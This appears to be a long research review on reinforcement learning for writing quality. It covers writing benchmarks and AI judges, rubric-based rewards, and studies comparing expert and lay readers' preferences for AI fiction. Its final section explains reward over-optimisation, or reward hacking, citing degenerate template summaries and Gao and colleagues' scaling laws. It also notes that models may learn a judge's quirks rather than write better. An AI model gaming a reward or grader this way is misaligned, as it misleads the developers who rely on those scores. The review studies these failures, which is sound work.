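The team built Arena-Write to track progress. It is a set of 100 writing requests, 40% of which call for more than 2,000 words. An AI judge compares the model's texts with those of six other models and converts the results into Elo-style points. Reinforcement learning raised the model's score from 200 to between 600 and 700 when it wrote its answers directly. When it planned first, it scored about 1,200. On this scale, a 500-point lead corresponds to a win rate of about 95%.

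The best version reached about 1,400 points, but before reinforcement learning it was also trained on 30 billion tokens of books, reports and academic papers, along with a few examples of planning by the earlier model. It started reinforcement learning above 1,000 points, so that stage added only the last 400 or so. The final LongWriter-Zero model used the same training process.

The team used Qwen2.5-72B as the judge for Arena-Write and also built its writing reward model from it, so the judge and the reward model may make the same mistakes. The judge's instructions also call for enough "depth, length, and detail", which could favour longer answers.

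In *POLARIS*, Rajendhran and colleagues asked 14 models for short stories and had an AI judge compare the stories with each other and with human-written ones. LongWriter-Zero came last. Its stories ran well over the requested length and were highly repetitive, despite training rewards meant to prevent both. The model may do better on reports and essays, which were part of its training.

### What WritingBench grades

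Wu, Mei and colleagues (2025) designed WritingBench to cover more kinds of writing than earlier tests, and much of the later work reports scores on it. It has 1,239 requests in six areas: academic and engineering work, finance and business, politics and law, literature and art, education, and advertising and marketing. Only about a fifth of the requests are in literature and art, so a model can raise its overall score substantially without writing better fiction.

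Two language models drafted the requests. Thirty annotators then gathered source material, such as financial statements and legal templates, and five experts revised unclear or unrealistic tasks. Some requests specify a style, format or length, such as a friendly tone that children can follow or a 500-word executive summary. Including source material, the requests average about 1,500 tokens, and the longest has more than 19,000.

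Wu and colleagues use a language model to write five grading criteria for each request. An AI critic then scores the response from 1 to 10 on each one, and the final score is the average. A legal opinion might lose points for ignoring a clause in the supplied statute, and a story for a flat ending. They report that this method agrees with people 83% of the time, compared with 65% and 59% for two methods that use the same criteria for every request.

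The critic is a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 50,000 examples collected with the help of language models. *WritingBench* allows responses of up to 16,000 tokens but gives the critic's input limit as 2,048. If that limit applied to the response being graded, the critic would not have received most of any long document.

Fine-tuning on writing that the benchmark's critic prefers can greatly raise a model's score. Wu and colleagues used the critic to select the better half of 24,000 writing examples, then fine-tuned two small models on them. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 6.35 to 8.49, and Qwen2.5-7B rose from 7.43 to 8.49. The best untuned model, the far larger DeepSeek-R1, scored 8.55. The two small models may have become much better writers, but they may also have learned the critic's preferences, since the same critic selected their training examples and graded the results.

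The same model's score also varies between papers. On a 100-point scale, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scored 79 in the original paper, 74 in *Writer-R1* and 65 in *From Coarse to Fine*. Scores are therefore only comparable within the same paper.

### How Writer-R1 learns

The writing reward for LongWriter-Zero came from people's choices, but the Writer-R1 team replaced those choices with written criteria. They started with 6,000 writing prompts and had Qwen3-32B rewrite and expand them into 19,000. For each prompt, the same model then built a rubric in three steps:

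1. It proposed 15 to 20 qualities that a good response should have, at least half of them specific to the request.
2. It merged overlapping qualities and dropped minor ones, leaving five to eight.
3. It described five to eight levels of performance for each quality, from clear failure to full success.

Each level covers two points, so a quality with five levels is worth up to 10 points and one with eight is worth up to 16. Because the reward is the total score divided by the maximum total, the quality with eight levels counts for 60% more than the one with five. A quality can thus gain weight just because the model described it in more levels.

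The writing model receives the rubric together with the request. For supervised fine-tuning, Qwen3-32B wrote five responses to each of 15,000 prompts, and the writing model learned from the one with the highest rubric score. For reinforcement learning, the writing model produced eight responses to each of about 4,000 other prompts, and Qwen3-32B scored them against the rubric. A separate 4-billion-parameter model supplies rubrics for new requests, so users don't need to write their own.

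*Writer-R1* includes a comparison that shows what each stage added. The scores below are for the 4-billion-parameter version on WritingBench, where the maximum is 1.

| Training | Score | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, Qwen3-4B | 0.681 | |
| SFT without rubrics | 0.725 | 0.044 |
| SFT with rubrics | 0.816 | 0.091 |
| SFT with rubrics, then reinforcement learning | 0.863 | 0.047 |

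Reinforcement learning contributed about a quarter of the total gain, and supplying rubrics contributed half. The rubrics may have contributed this much partly because WritingBench also uses a language model to generate its criteria from the request. A rubric written in a similar way probably covers much of what the critic scores.

Rubric quality also mattered. When Qwen3-32B wrote each rubric in one step instead of three, the final score was only 0.766. Reinforcement learning with these rubrics improved the overall score but lowered the score for academic and engineering writing from 0.78 to 0.74.

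The 8-billion-parameter Writer-R1 model also beat LongWriter-Zero on HelloBench, a test of longer writing, by 0.733 to 0.713. Its outputs averaged 1,835 words, about a third fewer than LongWriter-Zero's 2,712. It led on four of the five task types. On text completion, for example, it scored 0.725 with 2,921 words, compared with 0.659 and 4,936 words for LongWriter-Zero. The exception was open questions, where LongWriter-Zero scored 0.769 and Writer-R1 scored 0.670.

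Writer-R1 scored higher than LongWriter-Zero with fewer words, which suggests that its lead didn't come from length alone. But the lead is only 0.020, an AI judge assigned the scores, and the two systems differ in more than their rewards. Writer-R1 had a rubric to guide it, and its reinforcement learning stage capped outputs at 4,096 tokens, compared with 14,000 for LongWriter-Zero. The HelloBench results therefore don't show which system would write a better 10,000-word report.

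### Rewards without human choices

Two other systems show how far a "writing reward" can be from a reader's preference. *From Coarse to Fine* describes a reward model trained on pairs of responses written by DeepSeek-R1, one to a full request and the other to the same request with some requirements removed. For example, the full request might ask for a 120-word product description with two metaphors and a closing question, while the reduced version leaves out the closing question. The response to the full request is automatically labeled as better because it should meet more of the original requirements. The reward model learns from these pairs with the usual Bradley–Terry formula.

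This method produces unlimited training pairs without hiring anyone, and it teaches a skill that users want. But it can't teach the reward model to prefer a fresh metaphor to a stale one, since either would meet the requirement.

*UniCreative* combines an AI judge with fixed rules. The judge compares two texts by the model being trained, and the winner gets 2 points while the loser gets −2. A long piece loses 5 points if the model didn't write a plan first, and a short piece loses 5 if it did. Texts of the wrong length lose up to 5 more. A text that wins the comparison but breaks the planning rule therefore scores −3, below the −2 of a losing text that follows every rule.

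The reward in *POLARIS* is the score that Google's Gemini 3 Flash gives a story on a detailed rubric. The rubric adds points for qualities such as character depth and a distinctive voice, and deducts points for faults such as clichés and incoherence. Rajendhran and colleagues added a penalty for overwrought language after noticing that models trained towards the positive qualities wrote purple prose. They also included a human-written story in each group of the model's attempts. Because the human story usually scores higher, training moves the model towards it.

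| System | Human choices behind the quality reward |
|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Labellers' rankings of outputs |
| LongWriter-Zero | Labelled pairs, for one of three rewards |
| UniCreative | Mainly readers' votes on Reddit stories, used to train the AI judge |
| From Coarse to Fine | None |
| Writer-R1 | None |
| POLARIS | None, though human-written stories serve as examples |

By the strict definition, only InstructGPT fully counts as RLHF, and LongWriter-Zero and UniCreative count in part. The others show what reinforcement learning can do for writing when a model's assessment replaces human choices.

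### Which gains people have confirmed

AI judges measured the gains reported in *From Coarse to Fine*. On Arena-Write, for example, its training raised Qwen2.5-7B's win rate from 21.5% to 26.1%. The paper describes Arena-Write as a measure of human preference, but the instructions it reproduces are for an AI judge.

AI measures can also give conflicting results for the same training. When the team trained Qwen2.5-7B with SFT instead, its WritingBench score rose from 57.0 to 59.4, but its Arena-Write win rate fell from 21.5% to 16.5%.

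In *From Coarse to Fine*, people checked the reward model's test data. The team removed different numbers of requirements from requests, and three annotators with computer science backgrounds ranked the resulting responses. They were told to put requirements ahead of general impressions such as fluency. Their rankings correlated with the intended order at 0.957, and the reward model's at 0.946. This confirms that responses written without some of the requirements meet fewer of them, and that the reward model can detect the difference. It doesn't show that people prefer the trained model's writing.

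*Writer-R1* provides more direct human evidence. Four experts graded responses using WritingBench's criteria, without knowing which model had written them. The paper's 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.741, compared with 0.592 for its starting model and 0.684 for LongWriter-Zero. The gain of 0.149 over the starting model is close to the gains AI judges found, which ranged from 0.127 with GLM-5.1 to 0.177 with Kimi-K2.

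The experts saw an improvement, and the AI judges estimated its size fairly well. However, the experts scored the responses against criteria that a language model had written, so their scores measure how well each response met those criteria, not which one they would rather read. They also measured the gain from the whole method, including SFT and the rubrics, and most of the improvement in the earlier breakdown came before reinforcement learning.

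*POLARIS* tested a 9-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning and no new SFT stage. Two annotators rated texts by this model, its starting model and Qwen3.5-27B, again without knowing which model wrote which text. In their overall ratings, the trained model beat its starting model 67.5% of the time (95% interval, 55% to 80%) and was level with Qwen3.5-27B, at 51.2%.

The differences were larger when Gemini 3 Flash was the judge. On a separate set of story prompts, the trained model led its starting model by 333 points and the 27-billion-parameter model by 134, equivalent to win rates of about 87% and 68%. Part of the gap between the AI and human results may come from the different prompts and from disagreement between the two annotators, which would pull their figures towards 50%. But Gemini 3 Flash also supplied the training reward, so the trained model had learned to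 produce writing that this judge in particular rates highly.

The annotators' comments help explain the mixed result. They praised the trained model's distinctive voice and its attention to the prompt, but found some of its language heavy with jargon and some details contradictory. The model also still fell short on length, writing only about 72% of the requested amount when the prompt asked for 8,000 to 12,000 words, although its stories kept their quality much better than the starting model's did.

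### GPT-5.2 and the cost of other priorities

In January 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had "screwed up" GPT-5.2's writing. He explained that OpenAI had put most of its effort into reasoning and coding.

The admission shows that a model can improve at difficult technical tasks while its writing disappoints even its developer. It is weak evidence about RLHF, because Altman blamed OpenAI's priorities rather than a training method. Reinforcement learning on code and mathematics may have changed the model's style. OpenAI may also have collected too little preference data on writing, or given it too little weight. Researchers would need to compare versions of GPT-5.2 from before and after each stage of training to tell these explanations apart.

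Preference training caused a similar trade-off in InstructGPT. The 175-billion-parameter model scored 36.9 on French-to-English translation after SFT but 24.2 after RLHF on customers' requests. The score measures overlap with a reference translation, so some of the drop could reflect different wording rather than worse translation. When Ouyang and colleagues mixed ordinary text back into the reinforcement learning stage, the score recovered to 34.3, with little effect on labellers' preferences. Developers may likewise be able to protect a model's prose by keeping writing in the training mixture while they train other skills.

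Later OpenAI models have done well in some writing tests. GPT-5.4 came first in the story ranking by Rajendhran and colleagues, 110 points ahead of the human-written stories, equivalent to a win rate of about 65%. However, an AI judge picked the winners, and the ranking didn't include GPT-5.2, so it can't show how much the writing had improved since that model. In Arena's public voting on creative writing, models from Anthropic and Google were ahead of OpenAI's in November 2026. Neither ranking shows whether OpenAI changed its preference data, its rewards or something else after Altman's remark.

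## Fiction and literary prose: what experts and ordinary readers prefer

Expert writers and ordinary readers often disagree about AI-written fiction. In a 2026 experiment, trained writers strongly preferred human prose to prose from three widely used language models, while lay readers had no clear preference. But the experts preferred the AI prose when it came from a model trained further on the books of the author it was imitating. That extra training used no human preference data or rewards, which suggests that the model's earlier post-training had limited the quality of its prose, at least by the experts' standards.

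### Writers and models imitate the same authors

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) compared 28 writers with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. All but one of the writers had completed or were taking an MFA, a US graduate degree in creative writing, and nearly all had published fiction in literary magazines. They chose well-known authors from a list of 50 that included Alice Munro, Haruki Murakami and Sally Rooney, and wrote passages of 200 to 450 words in those authors' styles.

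Each task came with 20 excerpts from the author's work, a description of the style and a detailed outline of a real passage to recreate. The outline for Ottessa Moshfegh describes a narrator who records the news on September 11 and rewatches a woman leaping from one of the towers. Because the outline fixes the content, the contest tests how well someone can write a given scene, not whether they can invent one.

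The writers earned $75 per passage and had no time limit. Three of them wrote one passage each for every author, which produced 150 human passages. The three models received the same instructions and also wrote one passage each for every author, which produced another 150. The researchers then paired human and AI passages with the same content.

The 28 writers were also the expert judges, but none judged their own work. The lay judges were 131 college-educated people from the US and UK, recruited through Prolific. Three experts and five lay readers judged each pair without knowing that any of the texts came from an AI. The majority in each group decided the result. In a separate comparison, judges also saw the author's original passage and chose the text closer to its style. The table shows how often the majority preferred the human text. Its "fine-tuned" rows are for versions of GPT-4o trained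 on the authors' books.

| Comparison | Experts | Lay readers |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, prompted models | 82.7% | 44.0% |
| Quality, fine-tuned GPT-4o | 37.8% | 31.1% |
| Style, prompted models | 72.0% | 52.7% |
| Style, fine-tuned GPT-4o | 18.9% | 20.0% |

Lay readers preferred the fine-tuned AI passages but did not clearly prefer the prompted ones, although the paper's abstract describes them as consistently preferring AI writing. The 44.0% for prompted passages is based on 150 pairs and has a 95% interval from about 36% to 52%, so lay readers may have been evenly split on them.

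Majority votes also make a preference look stronger than single votes would. If every pair were equally hard and the three experts voted independently, an 82.7% majority result would mean that about 74% of individual votes favoured the human writing. That is still a large preference, but the 82.7% isn't directly comparable with the InstructGPT win rates, which count single judgements.

### What each group rewards

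The judges had to explain each choice, and lay readers and experts differed in their explanations as well as their votes. Lay readers often praised a passage because it flowed well, was better organised or easier to follow. They called writing moving or powerful but seldom explained how it produced that effect. The experts wrote longer explanations, averaging 126 words to the lay readers' 79, and discussed the narrator's point of view, the characters' motives, the imagery and the rhythm of particular sentences.

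These standards can conflict. In one pair of passages about a character named Kant who spends too much time online, an expert chose the one with the more eccentric narration, praising internet slang such as "turbocharged Like button" for making the character believable. A lay reader chose the other because the conversational style of the first was hard to follow. Another lay reader complained about the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, an author famous for long sentences. The complaint is reasonable as a judgement of how pleasant the passage was to read, but it penalises the writer for doing what the task asked.

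Experts also agreed with each other more than lay readers did. Chakrabarty and Dhillon measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. For quality, kappa ranged from 0.41 to 0.67 among experts and from 0.07 to 0.22 among lay readers. If chance agreement is 50%, two experts would pick the same text about 71% to 84% of the time, and two lay readers about 54% to 61%. Haste is a less likely explanation for the lay readers' low agreement than it would be in most crowd work, since the study paid $75 for judging ten pairs. Lay readers may want different things from prose, or may see little difference in quality between two competent passages.

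Most of the experts had studied in American creative writing programmes, which teach a particular set of values, so their agreement doesn't prove that they were right about quality. One of the writers said in a later interview that these programmes push everyone towards the same voice, much as AI does.

For preference training, it matters which group the labellers resemble. If they judge fiction as these lay readers did, the reasons they share will mostly be about clarity and ease of reading, and a reward model would learn those most reliably. Preferences that vary between labellers, such as a taste for an odd narrator, would largely cancel out. Strong optimisation can turn a slight preference into a dominant habit, so the trained model could end up writing much smoother and plainer prose than any of those readers would want.

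### What changed after fine-tuning

To see whether a model could do better, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on the works of 30 living authors from the list. They bought each author's ebooks and split them into passages of roughly 250 to 650 words. GPT-4o wrote a description of each passage, and they trained the model to produce the passage from its description. They left the contest passage out of the training data and checked that the outputs didn't copy it word for word.

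This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, yet the expert majority preferred the AI text for quality in 62.2% of the 90 pairs that tested these models. The confidence interval runs from about 52% to 72%, and it should be somewhat wider because each author accounts for three pairs. This is modest evidence that experts preferred the AI's prose. The evidence that the AI better captured the authors' styles is much stronger, since experts chose its text for style in 81.1% of pairs.

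In one pair, both passages imitate the novelist Marilynne Robinson, with a narrator who thinks about berries, longing and an absent companion named Sylvie. The human version wanders through the narrator's thoughts in a chatty voice. The fine-tuned version is more formal and uses repetition to build a rhythm ("The wind was dying, the sun was sinking"). An expert praised that sentence and thought the human version had trouble finding its rhythm. A lay reader also preferred the fine-tuned version, calling it very poetic.

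The clearest comparison is between GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning. Experts preferred its passages in 6 of 50 comparisons (12%) when it was only prompted, and in about 62% after fine-tuning. Lay readers' judgements of GPT-4o's quality didn't change significantly. They had already liked its prompted passages more than Claude's or Gemini's, so much of the apparent lay shift towards AI in the table comes from dropping those two models from the comparison.

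### Why post-training is a likely cause

Experts rejected the prompted GPT-4o's passages nearly nine times in ten, even though its prompt included 20 examples of the author's prose and a description of the style. GPT-4o had probably acquired much of the necessary skill in pretraining but was less likely to use it without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is a small addition to a model's training. Chakrabarty and Dhillon put the time needed for 20 novels at three to four hours, which is unlikely to be enough for a model to learn literary prose from nothing.

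Something must then have kept the released GPT-4o from showing this skill, possibly its post-training, which trains a model to answer as a helpful assistant. An assistant's habits of explaining what a scene means, using familiar phrases and tying up loose ends can spoil fiction. Chakrabarty and Dhillon suggest that fine-tuning removed the clichés, awkward phrasing and ornamental language that experts had used to identify AI text.

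The lay readers' votes fit this account. These readers already liked the prompted GPT-4o's prose about as much as the fine-tuned version's, as one would expect if people with similar tastes had guided GPT-4o's preference training. On this reading, preference training worked, but it fitted the prose to readers whose taste differs from the experts'.

The experiment can't confirm that account, because it didn't include the base model or a version of GPT-4o from partway through post-training. The model might have learned its assistant voice from OpenAI's supervised examples, before preference training. The instructions about what kind of request to expect might also have produced that voice. A stronger test would give the same outlines to the base, SFT and RLHF models and have the same experts judge what each one wrote.

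Fine-tuning also gave the model new information, since it used on average 583 times as many tokens of the author's work as the prompt did. The model may have improved because it learned the author's vocabulary, imagery and recurring subjects, rather than because it lost the assistant's usual style. To separate these effects, researchers could fine-tune a model on several authors' books and then ask it to imitate an author left out of the fine-tuning. If experts liked the result just as much, the gain would come mostly from losing the assistant's style.

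The extra information also gave the model an advantage over the human writers, who received only the 20 excerpts, though they could choose authors they already knew well. The writers were paid to imitate other authors, and Chakrabarty and Dhillon acknowledge that people trained to develop their own style may not be especially good mimics. The result doesn't show that a fine-tuned model would also beat these writers when they write their own stories.

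There are smaller problems too. The fine-tuned models imitated 30 living authors, while the prompted models imitated all 50, so their tasks differed. The study fine-tuned only GPT-4o because the other two companies didn't offer fine-tuning for their models. All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may need less help to satisfy experts.

Supervised training on good fiction doesn't always help, as Rajendhran and colleagues found with a model much smaller than GPT-4o. Their model had to plan and finish whole stories, whereas GPT-4o only had to turn a detailed outline into a page of prose.

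Some experts later doubted their own choices. Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the writers after the contest and showed them cases where they had preferred the AI's writing. One said they had been "looking primarily for just readability" and might have picked the easier passage over the more original one. Even trained readers may prefer smooth prose when they judge many short passages out of context. Other writers were alarmed, and one began to wonder what in their own writing a model couldn't mimic.

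### Whole stories and ordinary readers

A 450-word passage can show style, but a story also needs a plot and an ending. *Bot or not*, by Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University, is a study of complete short stories published in *Judgment and Decision Making* in August 2026. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 1,682 adults each read one of six stories, three written by people and three by ChatGPT on comparable themes. The researchers told each reader either that a person had written the story or that an AI had, and for some readers this was false.

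Mixing true and false authorship labels lets researchers separate the effect of the text from the effect of who readers think wrote it. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’ tastes* (2026) reports that readers rated the ChatGPT stories 6% higher for quality and 8% more engaging than the human ones. Readers who thought a person had written the ChatGPT stories rated them highest, about 3% higher again.

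A 6% difference in average ratings is smaller than it may sound. Suppose the human stories averaged 5 on a 7-point scale and the AI stories averaged 5.3, with a standard deviation of 1.2. If one random reader rated an AI story and another rated a human story, the AI story would get the higher rating about 57% of the time.

Each story had about 280 readers, so the result is precise for these six stories. It is not precise for AI fiction in general, because the study used only three human stories and three from ChatGPT. One weak human story or one unusually good ChatGPT story could account for much of the gap. Repeating the study with 60 stories and the same number of readers would give a better estimate of how human and ChatGPT stories compare.

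An informal test in 2025 pointed the same way. The fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence posted eight stories of about 350 words, half by established fantasy authors and half by ChatGPT, and asked blog readers to rate them and guess which were which. Lawrence (2025) reported that an AI story received the highest rating and that the AI stories had the higher average. He stressed that the test wasn't scientifically rigorous, and PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories* gives the stories' length as a reason for caution. An author known for long novels may not be at their best in 350 words.

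Earlier results were less favourable to AI. The University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024) describes research in which ChatGPT's stories were nearly as good as human ones. The models may have improved since then, but the studies also used different stories, which could explain the difference.

These results are compatible with the experts' strong preference for human prose over prompted models, because Sears and Weisberg recruited general readers, and the lay readers in the imitation contest didn't favour human writing either. No study here has had experts judge whole stories by prompted and fine-tuned models under the same conditions. The human writing also differed between the two studies. The imitation contest used MFA writers imitating famous authors, while Sears and Weisberg used three stories that may not be typical of published fiction.

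How readers gave their opinions also matters. In the imitation contest, they saw two versions of one scene side by side, which draws attention to small differences in wording. In the rating study in *Bot or not*, each reader saw a single story, as someone reading for pleasure would. A cliché that makes a passage lose a side-by-side comparison may barely lower its rating when readers see the passage alone.

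Neither experiment tested anything as long as a novel, but sales offer some indirect evidence about books. In *AI-Generated Stories Outperform Human Writing in Reader Ratings*, Holloway mentions a study by Chakrabarty of more than 14,000 self-published titles, in which those with signs of AI generation sold less than their human-written counterparts. Readers may have liked those books less, but buyers decide before they read, so the lower sales could equally reflect weak marketing, poor covers or a suspicion that AI wrote the book.

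### How authorship labels change ratings

PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* describes 16 experiments with 27,491 participants. In the first five, everyone read poems or stories by ChatGPT, but the researchers told some readers that a person had written them. Readers gave lower ratings when they thought the author was a machine. The difference held for poetry and prose, for first-person and third-person narration, and for stories about humans, animals, aliens and robots.

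Since the words were the same, the difference in ratings can only come from the label. The University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* reports that the bias against AI-labeled writing persisted even when researchers tried to reduce it during the experiments. The Florida research found that an AI label lowered ratings even for stories that people had written.

A comparison that reveals the author therefore measures readers' responses to both the label and the text. In *Bot or not*, readers preferred ChatGPT's prose but also favoured stories labelled "human", so labelling the stories correctly would have hidden part of the prose's advantage.

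Hiding the label works only if readers can't guess it. In two further studies in *Bot or not*, 905 adults read one AI story and one human story, guessed who had written each, and did no better than chance. Il Foglio reports that 39% of answers were correct in one study and 52% in the other. If guessing would score 50%, 39% is low enough to suggest that readers tended to mistake the AI story for the human one. They may have assumed that a person wrote the better story. Weisberg told the German news agency dpa that people underestimate AI because they assume creative writing needs emotional understanding and lived experience (*People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI*, The Star, 2026).

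Readers who reported more experience with AI guessed authorship better, while those who reported more knowledge of literature did not. Using chatbots probably teaches people to recognise patterns common in their writing. Literary knowledge may still help readers judge fiction, because identifying the author and judging the prose are separate skills. The experts in the imitation contest, who also saw no labels, rejected most of the prompted models' passages on writing quality.

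People's preference for human authorship may be a real preference and not just a bias to correct. Someone who reads a memoir to learn about another person's life loses something if no such person exists, even if every sentence stays the same. But blind judgements are the better evidence of whether RLHF improves prose, because training changes only the words.

### Learning from experts' edits

If experts notice faults that other readers miss, developers could collect preferences from experts. But the better of two AI drafts may still be poor, so Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, trained reward models on experts' edits. When a writer deletes a cliché or a sentence that explains too much, the draft and the edited version differ mainly where the draft was faulty.

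LAMP, short for "Language model Authored, Manually Polished", is a collection of such edits. It contains 1,282 paragraphs of fiction and non-fiction by language models, each 150 to 400 words long, along with versions that expert writers edited. Each version has a quality score from 1 to 10. The edited version is assumed to be better, so no separate vote is needed.

The team used 1,000 of these pairs to train three kinds of reward model. The first learned to pick the edited paragraph out of a pair, with every pair presented in both orders to prevent position bias. The second learned to predict the quality score of a single paragraph, and the third learned both tasks. The team built these models on Llama 3.1 70B and on ModernBERT-Large, a much smaller model that processes text but doesn't generate it. They also trained a few of the Llama models on explanations of why one paragraph was better,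 which Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote after being given examples by two professional writers.

To test the reward models, the team assembled 4,729 judgements of writing quality from five sources. Four sources contained expert judgements, and the fifth contained public votes from Arena, which made up 41% of the total. The best reward model was right 74% of the time. General-purpose language models scored close to 50%, as the average judge did on WritingPreferenceBench, and did especially badly when comparing a human-written text with an AI-written one.

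One example in the paper shows how such a judge can go wrong. A language model compared a restaurant scene by Annie Ernaux, the 2022 Nobel laureate in literature, with an AI version in which the narrator announces that this was the moment when social class became visible to them. The model rated the AI version higher, citing its streamlined prose and smoother flow. Lay readers mentioned much the same qualities in the later imitation contest, where expert judges faulted another imitation of Ernaux for spelling out the class difference instead of letting the scene convey it.

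The 74% may partly reflect an ability to detect AI text. In LAMP, the better version always contains some human writing, so a reward model could score well by learning to recognise signs of human writing. That would also help on the benchmark's comparisons between human and AI text, but it would be little use for choosing between two AI drafts, which is what a reward model has to do during training.

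In a more direct test, the team trained a model on the experts' edits to find weak spots in an AI draft, suggest changes and produce a revised paragraph. The model generated several revisions of each draft and the reward model ranked them, which is best-of-n applied to edits instead of first drafts. Nine experienced writers then judged the results on prompts covering fiction, non-fiction and marketing. They agreed with the reward model's preference 66% of the time, and 72.2% when its scores for two texts differed by more than one point.

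Since all the texts came from language models, recognising human writing can't explain that agreement. LitBench's reward model reached only 56.4% in a similar test with crowd workers. The tests aren't equivalent, because paragraphs are easier to judge than stories and experts agree with each other more than crowd workers do. But Chakrabarty and colleagues needed only 1,000 edited pairs, compared with about 44,000 pairs of Reddit stories for LitBench. A little careful expert work may therefore be more useful than many quick votes.

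## When more optimisation makes the text worse

Training against a reward model improves writing only up to a point. After that, the reward keeps rising but readers like the texts less. This is over-optimisation, which many researchers call reward hacking. Researchers have found it in summaries, responses to general requests and, in 2026, short stories. Developers can postpone the decline, but each method requires more labelling or computing power, or gives up part of the gain.

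### Why a reward model fails far from its training texts

A reward model learns from a limited set of comparisons, mostly between texts by the SFT model and other early versions of the language model. Its scores are informative on similar texts. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring texts more likely, including those whose high scores are errors.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, distinguish several ways this can go wrong. The mildest is random error. Suppose a text's score is its true quality plus an unrelated error, and both follow a normal distribution. The share of any rise in score that reflects better quality is then

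Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

If quality and the random error in the score have equal variance, a text that scores 2 points above average is on average only 1 point better than average. Quality still rises with the score on average, so this kind of error can't explain why texts get worse.

More optimisation makes the text worse only when the policy writes texts unlike those in the training comparisons. A feature that went with quality in those comparisons may stop doing so in larger amounts. Gao and colleagues give the example of length, the feature that models exploit most often. The same could happen with imagery. If labellers preferred stories with one striking metaphor to stories with none, the reward model may score a story with twenty metaphors higher still, though no labeller judged such a story. Wang and colleagues say that optimisation pushes the policy towards kinds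 of text that the training data barely covered, where superficial signs of quality dominate the score.

### The 2020 summaries

Stiennon and colleagues showed this with human judges. They trained several policies against the same reward model, an earlier version of the one used for their main results, with different KL penalties, so some policies moved further from the SFT model than others. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with the human-written ones.

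Light optimisation improved the summaries. As optimisation increased, labellers' preference for them fell below what the reward model predicted. Eventually, higher rewards went with summaries that people liked less.

The policies moved far from the SFT model. With penalty coefficients of 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05, they ended at KL divergences of 3.8, 9.4 and 19. The worst published examples come from a policy at 250. For a 50-token summary, a divergence of 19 makes each token on average about 1.5 times as likely as under the SFT model, and a divergence of 250 makes it about 150 times as likely. The policies in the team's main results stopped at 18 and 14.

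At 250, nearly every summary followed the same template. Someone "stubbornly" does something despite a "reasonable compromise offer", this is "negatively effecting" some part of life, and the summary ends with swearing and a misspelled plea for help. The summary of a post about a broken fridge begins "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer". Another post came from a 28-year-old who wanted to learn gymnastics, and its summary described him as stubbornly putting it off.

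The team points out that the summaries still gave the rough gist of the posts. Each stock phrase also resembles something a good summary of a relationship post might include, such as what the writer has tried, what harm the problem does or what help they want. The reward model had probably learned to reward those elements without learning that they should be true, readable or different from one post to the next.

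### The shape of the curve

Tracing the rise and fall in detail would take a huge number of human judgements, so Gao and colleagues replaced the humans with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to choose between pairs of responses to InstructGPT-style requests, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those choices. Finally, they optimised against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

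They measured the distance d from the starting model as the square root of the KL divergence. The gold score, set to zero for the starting model, closely followed these formulas:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

Here α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how fast over-optimisation reduces the gain. Quality peaks where the slope is zero, at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. With α = 1 and β = 0.3, reinforcement learning peaks near d = 10.3. The following curve uses these values, which are only illustrative.

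| Distance d | KL divergence | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 25 | 2.59 |
| 10.3 | 106 | 3.09 |
| 20 | 400 | 2.03 |
| 28 | 784 | 0.01 |
| 35 | 1,225 | −2.33 |

By d = 28 the policy is no better than the model it started from, and beyond that it is worse. The curve is fairly flat around its peak, so a developer doesn't need to stop exactly there. Stopping anywhere between d = 7 and d = 15 keeps at least 90% of the maximum gain.

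The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right very close to the starting model, because its slope there would be infinite.

Larger proxy reward models had a smaller β, while α hardly changed under reinforcement learning. In the example, cutting β from 0.3 to 0.25 moves the peak from d = 10.3 to d = 20.1 and raises the best score from 3.1 to 5.0. Training the proxy on more comparisons also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance.

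Best-of-n and reinforcement learning can't be compared by their distance from the starting model, because reinforcement learning moves much further for the same improvement. At the same proxy score, their curves looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found a similar rise and fall with DPO and related methods, which don't use a separate reward model.

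All these curves show how far a proxy departs from the gold model, which is an imperfect substitute for people. Gao and colleagues note that labellers' choices can also differ from what people really want, a difference their experiment leaves out.

### Short stories

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, applied the gold-and-proxy method to fiction. They trained their gold judge, a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters, on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories from LitBench to pick the story with more votes in each pair. It picked the higher-voted story in 79% of new pairs. They then used its choices between other human-written stories to train smaller proxy judges.

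During training, the policy wrote two stories for each prompt and a proxy judge compared them in both orders. If one story came out ahead across the two comparisons, DPO moved the policy towards it. Every ten steps the team collected a new set of stories. The proxy and gold judges each compared stories from different stages, and the team calculated a separate set of Elo-style ratings from each judge's results.

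The team varied the size of the judge (0.6 to 14 billion parameters), the size of the policy (0.6 to 8 billion) and how strongly DPO held the policy to its starting model. They also compared answer-only judges, trained through SFT to give just a verdict, with thinking judges, trained through reinforcement learning to write out their reasoning first.

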